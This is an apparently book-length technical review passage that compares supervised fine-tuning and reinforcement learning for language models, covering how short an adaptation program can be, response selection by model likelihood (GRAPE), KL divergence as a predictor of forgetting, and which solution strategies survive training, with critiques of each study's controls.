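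The experiments used SmolLM3 3B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, all taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

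The shortest programs were mostly prompts. The code to run a prompt takes 3,704 bits, so if the 4,358-bit program was a prompt, its compressed text took only about 650 bits. This would be especially clear evidence that the model already had the capability, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the measure to answer both critics. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that scores keep rising with more data. The new definition allows for this, because a higher target score can require a longer program. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical image file. That program was roughly 275 times as long as the shorter one and scored six percentage points higher. Even the largest programs tested did not improve on it much.

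They reply to Chen and colleagues that superficial changes need not be confined to the output layer. When they trained only this layer of Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was long and scored low compared with the alternatives. So if training only the output layer fails on a task, that doesn't show that the task needs much new information.

Both replies seem right, but they also make the hypothesis easier to satisfy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short a program or how high a score must be, so readers have to judge from the curve. Every program they found gives only an upper bound on a task's complexity, so finding a short one supports the hypothesis, but failing to find one doesn't refute it, because a shorter program may exist. The comparison also depends on how long a program would have to be without a model, which they could not estimate.

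Their comparison of training stages needs more caution. The first-stage version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, while the fully trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. The researchers interpret this as evidence that later training makes existing abilities easier to reach. However, the later training of both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 included GSM8K training data, so short programs may have been enough because the models had already been trained on the task. This does not affect the 72.2% result, which came from a first-stage model, although ordinary pretraining text may well contain similar questions.

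Researchers also can't infer from a program's short length whether it will transfer to a different task, because its score is an average over one distribution of inputs. A prompt that makes a model good at school arithmetic might fail when the problems use an unfamiliar rule, as in the card game with new values for the jack, queen and king. The online shop could have a very short program that answers its archived emails perfectly but gives every live-chat customer the old returns period. Researchers would have to estimate the complexity of the shifted task separately, using inputs from the target distribution.

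### Controls for claiming a new capability

Suppose researchers fine-tune a base model on 1,000 arithmetic problems and its score rises from 15% to 50%. They would need to rule out several other explanations before concluding that the model had gained a new capability.

Researchers should first test the base model with solved examples in its prompt and a scoring program that accepts any clear answer, whatever its layout. If it then scores nearly as well as the tuned model, tuning has mostly had the same effect as the prompt. They should also sample many answers to each problem, as Gekhman and colleagues did, to find out whether the model is sometimes right. Sampling works only when answers are hard to guess, because with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time.

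The researchers could train a second copy of the model on the same problems with the solutions shuffled, so that every response has the right layout but belongs to a different problem. This copy should learn the format without the skill. If it scores 30%, format can account for 15 of the 35 points gained. For tasks with fixed labels, this control also measures how much a model gains just by guessing among the permitted answers.

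The test problems should be new, and any comparison model should have had the same exposure to the task. Some problems should also require the skill in a form that the tuning data lack, such as larger numbers or an extra step. Any preference test must be accompanied by an accuracy score, because GPT-4o often favoured the weaker arithmetic model.

Studies of factual knowledge need another control, because the questions a model gets wrong may differ from the rest in difficulty as well as familiarity. Ren and colleagues removed that difference by keeping the questions fixed and changing only the answers. But changing the answers can introduce a new pattern, so researchers should check whether a simple rule, such as rejecting the model's first choice, fits all the new answers.

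Even with these controls, some results would be open to interpretation. For example, the base model might solve a kind of problem in 5% of attempts and the tuned model in 80%. Whether this counts as a new capability depends on how often a model must succeed to be considered able to do the task, so researchers should set that threshold before running the test and report both rates.

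## Answers supplied from outside and answers the model generates

Training a model on correct answers to questions that suit the target task can still make it worse at other tasks. The answers may also suit the target task but differ greatly from anything the model would have written itself. Suppose someone asks a model how many feet there are in 3 miles, and the model gives these probabilities to three answers.

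| Answer | Probability under the model | Loss on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5,280 = 15,840 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 5,280 + 5,280 + 5,280 = 15,840 | 1% | 4.6 |
| 24 furlongs of 660 feet make 15,840 | 0.01% | 9.2 |

All three answers are correct and on the same subject, so a developer who selects data by closeness to the task has little reason to prefer one over the others. But SFT on the furlong answer has to change the model much more than SFT on the first. The same weights also produce the model's answers to other requests, so those answers may change too.

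### Choosing the response that fits

Harada and colleagues found that datasets with low perplexity led to larger gains, but their datasets also differed in subject and length. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, kept the instructions the same and varied the responses. Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each instruction, computes the probability that the untuned model assigns to each, and keeps the most likely one for ordinary SFT. Scoring a response takes a single forward pass and no gradients, so GRAPE needs much less computation than LESS.

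The researchers first tried the method on about 80,000 mathematics, programming and logic problems from the UltraInteract dataset. Six other models wrote about ten further responses per problem, and the researchers removed responses with wrong final answers. The table shows average scores on programming and mathematics tests.

| Training responses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
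|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 | 20.3 | 45.1 |
| All from Llama 3.1 405B | 32.7 | 38.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| Three times as many, at random | 32.7 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 39.4 |
| Most likely under the model itself | 36.3 | 41.5 | 24.1 | 56.7 |

The best-fitting responses beat those of the strongest model in the pool by 2.7 to 13.8 points. Tripling the number of correct responses without regard to fit never beat the original dataset and did worse for three models.

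Qwen's gain over the original dataset is probably overstated. With that dataset, its two scores on TheoremQA, a set of mathematical problems, are 14.6 and 10.5, identical to those of the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, which looks like a copying error. If Qwen's true scores were close to the 33.3 and 31.2 it reached with the 405-billion-parameter model's responses, the gain would be about 7 points instead of 11.6.

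In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 350,400 instructions from the training data for Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, each with at least two existing responses. They generated no new ones and didn't check the answers. The averages below cover mathematics, programming, knowledge, reasoning and chat.

| Responses used | Number | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
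| Random | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Most likely | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

(The paper's results label the first row "Highest", apparently by mistake, since the text describes a comparison with the lowest-probability responses.)

The ordering from least to most likely is the same for all three models, which is good evidence that a response's probability matters. It is less clear what improved, because the average gives double weight to AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges chat responses. For Qwen, that test accounts for about two thirds of the lead over random selection, while the MMLU score rose by only 0.2 points.

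The responses a model assigns high probability might also be better responses. In the first experiment, checking final answers controls for correctness but not for clarity. Another experiment controlled for authorship by sampling ten responses per instruction from Qwen2.5-72B and training Mistral on the ones it assigned the highest probability. Mistral then won 33.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 24.3% after training on an existing dataset of Qwen2.5-72B responses. This rules out a difference between authors, but the chosen responses could still be the clearest of the ten. A more informative test would train Mistral on Llama's selection and Llama on Mistral's. If each did equally well on the other's data, the selected responses would be better for any model, and their fit to a particular model would not explain the gain.

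GRAPE's score also favors short responses, because the paper defines it as the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every token. A 20-token response with a probability of 0.5 per token scores higher than a 200-token response with 0.9 per token, even though the longer one fits the model's predictions much better token by token.

A model's own responses should fit it best, but they weren't the best training data in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They trained one copy of a model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy on those. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 after this training, compared with 36.8 after training on the original UltraInteract data, and the other two models also scored lower. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of variety in the generated solutions, but wrong solutions, if any remained in the data, could also explain it.

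### Forgetting and KL divergence

Training on unlikely responses may also damage what the model could already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts this forgetting, and settled on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_0$ is the model before the training in question, $p_\theta$ is the model after it, and the prompts $x$ come from the new task. A developer can therefore compute it without any data from the old tasks. This is a different quantity from the divergence that SFT minimises, which runs from the training data to the model.

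Researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) and under many settings. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, larger models supplied the answers. Each version was then tested on six unrelated benchmarks. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on these benchmarks barely changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry questions.

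To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues designed a task simple enough that they could train a small network on it hundreds of times. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, the network must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They had also trained the network to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on those pictures.

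A network can reach the same accuracy by changing a little or a lot. Suppose any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, and the network gives each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. If training removes the odd digits and rescales the even ones to 20% each, the network is always right, and the divergence from the new network to the old one is $\ln(1/0.8)=0.22$ nats. If training teaches it to answer "0" for every even digit, it is also always right, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.16)=1.83$ nats.

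Across both training methods, the KL divergence from the old network to the new one predicted forgetting in this task with an $R^2$ of 0.96, using a fitted quadratic curve. Measures of how far the weights or activations had moved reached at most 0.58. For the language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was 0.71. When the researchers trained the network with SFT on labels chosen to be always correct and as close as possible to its original answers, it forgot less than it did with RL. SFT can therefore preserve old skills better than RL if the labels are close enough to what the model would have said.

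Language models have no such ideal labels, but RL comes close to them because it trains on-policy, on responses the current model generates. To test whether on-policy training was the cause, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | Forgets little | Forgets little (standard RL) |
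| Answers from elsewhere | Forgets more (SFT) | Forgets more |

One method samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes it on the rest, then repeats the process with the updated model. This method behaved much like RL even though it never trained on wrong answers, so the source of the answers was what mattered.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting one. The proof measures closeness by $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_0)$, the reverse of the divergence in their law of forgetting. The direction matters because $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$ is infinite if the old model gave wrong answers any probability and the new one never gives them. In the digit task the two directions predicted forgetting about equally well (0.96 and 0.93), so the proof supports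 the general idea, though not the exact law. It also assumes a family of models with a convenient geometry that neural networks don't generally have.

### Two humps on a line

RL preserves old behavior better than SFT, which is surprising given the usual intuition about KL divergence. SFT penalizes the model heavily for missing anything in the data, so one might expect it to spread the model's probability widely and keep old behavior. RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to an ideal distribution. This tends to concentrate probability on one region, called a mode, so one might expect RL to abandon the old region for the new one.

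In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) use bell curves on a number line to explain what goes wrong with this intuition. The ideal distribution has a large hump centred on −3, representing old knowledge, and a small one centred on 3.5, representing the new task. They measure how much the model's distribution overlaps with each hump on a scale from 0 to 1, and count a gain in overlap with the new hump as learning and a loss of overlap with the old one as forgetting.

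If the model is a single bell curve that starts over the old hump, SFT retains slightly more of its overlap with that hump than RL does, as intuition suggests. By the time overlap with the new hump has risen by 0.9, overlap with the old hump has fallen by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under RL. Both lose overlap because a single curve can't be centered on both humps, so it has to move away from the old one.

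The result changes when the model has two curves of its own, one with 75% of the probability near the old hump and one with 25% at 0.5, some way short of the new hump. SFT now loses 0.12 of the old overlap, while RL keeps nearly all of it. The SFT examples all come from the new hump, so the 75% of probability near the old one contributes little to fitting them. Moving it all to the second curve would cut the loss by $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, even if that curve stayed where it was. Under RL, moving the old curve would gain little because it already lies where the ideal distribution has plenty of probability. The second curve lies where the ideal has almost none, so RL moves it to the new hump.

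A language model can answer in many ways, so the version with two curves is probably the better analogy. It is still limited, because the simulation has one distribution of outputs and no prompts, whereas developers worry about forgetting on prompts absent from the new training data. The simulation does predict a limit to RL. When Chen and colleagues moved the new hump further from the model's second curve, RL began to cause forgetting too.

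Their experiments on real models are consistent with the main claim. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown, then tested them on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the SFT answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

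| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing RL's penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm learned less but generally also forgot little.

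Generating new answers at every training step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tried two versions of SFT on the model's own correct answers that need less. Forgetting was still severe when the starting model generated all the answers once, before training. When the model instead generated a new set at the start of each pass through the data, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting.

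### Where the KL account fails

The severe forgetting after training on answers generated once is hard to explain with the KL account. Shenfeld and colleagues show mathematically that sampling from the starting model and keeping only the correct answers gives exactly the always-correct distribution closest to that model in KL divergence. SFT on those answers should therefore cause very little forgetting, as training the digit network on its ideal labels did.

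Finite data may explain the difference. The digit network could learn a whole distribution over ten labels, but Chen and colleagues had at most five of the countless possible answers to each question and trained on them twice. A model can fit those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. The measured divergences are consistent with this explanation. For Llama 3.2 1B trained on MMLU, the KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3 after training on a fixed set of its own answers and 4.1 after RL.

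Other measurements contradict the law more directly. When the same model was trained on MMLU, its own fixed answers led to a lower divergence than the 70-billion-parameter model's answers (39.3 against 48.4), but a larger loss on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9). A small Qwen model showed the same reversal. Across two small models, three methods and three tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. That figure probably understates the relationship, because it pools tasks whose divergences are on very different scales. For example, SFT caused the Llama model about as much forgetting on Countdown as on MMLU, though the divergences were 1,254.7 and 48.4. Within each task, RL always had by far the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. KL divergence seems to distinguish RL from SFT reliably, but not one kind of SFT from another.

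In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with RL and with SFT. The RL model kept more of its old skill than the SFT model, although its outputs had diverged further from the original model's.

The researchers suggest that preserved internal circuits explain retention better. A circuit here is a set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. To find it, they swapped each head's activity between two versions of a question, for example with the answer options exchanged, and looked for a small set of heads whose swapped activity changed the answer. The circuit had 297 heads in the original model, 296 after RL and 265 after SFT. The RL circuit contained about 68% of the original circuit's heads, and the SFT circuit contained 52%.

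Some of that gap comes from the circuits' different sizes. The original circuit includes about half of all the model's heads, and 296 heads picked at random would contain about 51% of it, while 265 would contain about 46%. The RL circuit's overlap with the original is thus 17 points above chance and the SFT circuit's is 6 points above. That difference is still clear, but the comparison with chance makes the SFT circuit look nearly unrelated to the original.

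The study has two weaknesses as a counterexample to the law. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, but the law concerns divergence on the new task. They also trained their RL model from the SFT model, so they compared SFT followed by RL with SFT alone. The result does challenge the broader idea that a model keeps its skills only if its outputs stay similar. For example, a model that starts every correct answer with a new phrase has a large divergence and the same accuracy.

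### Strategies that the teacher never showed

The answers also determine which ways of solving a problem the model practises. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, treat each response as a choice of strategy followed by its execution, and compare which strategies survive training. For a new problem $x'$, let $c(x',x_i)$ be its overlap with training problem $x_i$. After very long training, the only strategies $z$ that survive are those that maximise

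$$\sum_i c(x',x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z\ \text{works on}\ x_i]\ \text{for RL},\qquad \sum_i c(x',x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z=z_i]\ \text{for SFT},$$

where $z_i$ is the strategy that the teacher demonstrated on problem $i$.

Suppose three training problems overlap equally with a new one, and algebra and drawing a diagram both work on all three. The teacher used algebra twice and a diagram once. For RL, a strategy's total is the number of problems it solves, so both strategies have 3 and the model keeps using them in their original proportions, say 60% algebra and 40% diagrams. For SFT, the total is the number of times the teacher used the strategy, so algebra has 2, diagrams have 1, and the model stops using diagrams. If the new problem can be solved only with a diagram, the SFT model always fails.

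RL can also lose strategies. If diagrams had worked on only two of the three training problems, the totals for RL would be 3 and 2, and RL would lose diagrams too. The theorem describes an idealised end point of training, assuming a simple model, unrelated training problems and a vanishing penalty for moving away from the starting model. Real training stops much earlier, so a strategy would become rare before it became impossible.

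Cheng and colleagues conclude that the results of supervised fine-tuning depend heavily on how well the teacher matches the student. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 40,000 mathematical solutions from Qwen3-32B. Outside mathematics, Qwen got worse in many areas but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, while Gemma got worse in every area. Their theory predicts this result, because a Qwen teacher should suit a Qwen student better.

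But they didn't vary the teacher, and the students differ in more than family. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so it had more existing ability to lose. The two models' scores also moved in opposite directions on many tests after RL on identical problems, which involved no teacher. Training both students on solutions from a Gemma teacher would show how much the match contributes, and the pattern should reverse if the match is the cause.

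### Mixed sources and more answers per question

A teacher who shows several solutions to each problem demonstrates more strategies. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to the claim by Chu and colleagues, whose card game and navigation tests appeared earlier, tested whether SFT falls behind RL simply because it usually has less data with several solutions per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and measured its average score on twelve benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning. RL raised that average from 33.8 to 43.8.

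SFT first used one correct answer per problem, from either Qwen3-14B or a copy of the student already trained with RL. Either source made the student about as good at mathematics as RL did. On other reasoning tasks, the copy's answers gave better results than Qwen3-14B's, although the copy is the weaker model. A mixture of 70% from the copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B did better still, but remained below RL.

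RL had used eight answers per problem, so the researchers next matched the amount of data in three ways.

| What SFT matched | Training answers | Reasoning outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that RL solved at least once | About 10,000 | Better than one answer for every problem |
| Correct answers seen in RL | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| All answers seen in RL, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | Comparable to RL |

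A mixture of 138,000 answers, 90% from the copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, beat RL. About 98,000 of the answers in these largest sets were wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong result can still contain useful steps.

They attribute the benefit of scale to rare methods of solution. A language model identified 138 methods in the training answers, most of them uncommon. Models trained on more answers per problem used the rare methods more often on general benchmarks and solved more questions with them. However, a larger dataset also has more of everything else, so the rare methods may not explain the benefit. Removing them while keeping the number of answers the same would test this explanation directly.

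The scores outside mathematics also depend partly on format. On MMLU-Pro, the untuned model scored 9.2%, RL raised this to 45.7%, and SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem lowered it to 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so a model at 1.1% is almost certainly giving answers that the scoring program can't read. This benchmark accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that RL added to the average, so some of the apparent improvement in reasoning probably comes from answers being easier for the program to read.

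Like the card-game results of Lin and colleagues, these results don't make RL unnecessary, because most of the best dataset came from a model already trained with RL.

### When the model has no correct answer to learn from

On-policy training can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. The RL method in most of these studies, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

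$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about the task from them. SFT on the model's own correct answers also fails, because there are none to train on. Sampling more answers helps only if the model has some chance of success. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a group of 8 answers contains a correct one 0.8% of the time, and a group of 1,024 does 64% of the time.

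Amplifying rare successes can look like the creation of a new ability. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with RL on mathematics, and its success rate on a planning task called BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. The share of BoxNet problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Across six benchmarks, 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may still have been capable of these strategies, because a strategy it uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of being missing from 16 answers.

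Training on outside answers can teach a model what it lacks, but it can also weaken the model's other abilities. In the table from Chen and colleagues, SFT on a larger model's answers improved Llama's instruction following more than RL did, but lowered its performance on other tasks far more. Answers to questions the model can't solve itself may be especially harmful. Hou and colleagues got better reasoning outside mathematics when they left out the problems that the model had never solved during RL, even though this cut the training set by about a third.

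Some information has to come from outside the model, whatever the training method. The online shop's model has learned that customers have 30 days to return a parcel, and it may never say 14, the number in the new policy. Even if it sometimes guesses 14, RL can reward the guess only if the program that checks the answers contains the new policy. The shop could put the policy in the prompt, let the model write replies in its own words, and then train it on the correct replies with the policy removed from the prompt. The new fact would then come from the shop, and the rest of each reply from the model's own distribution.
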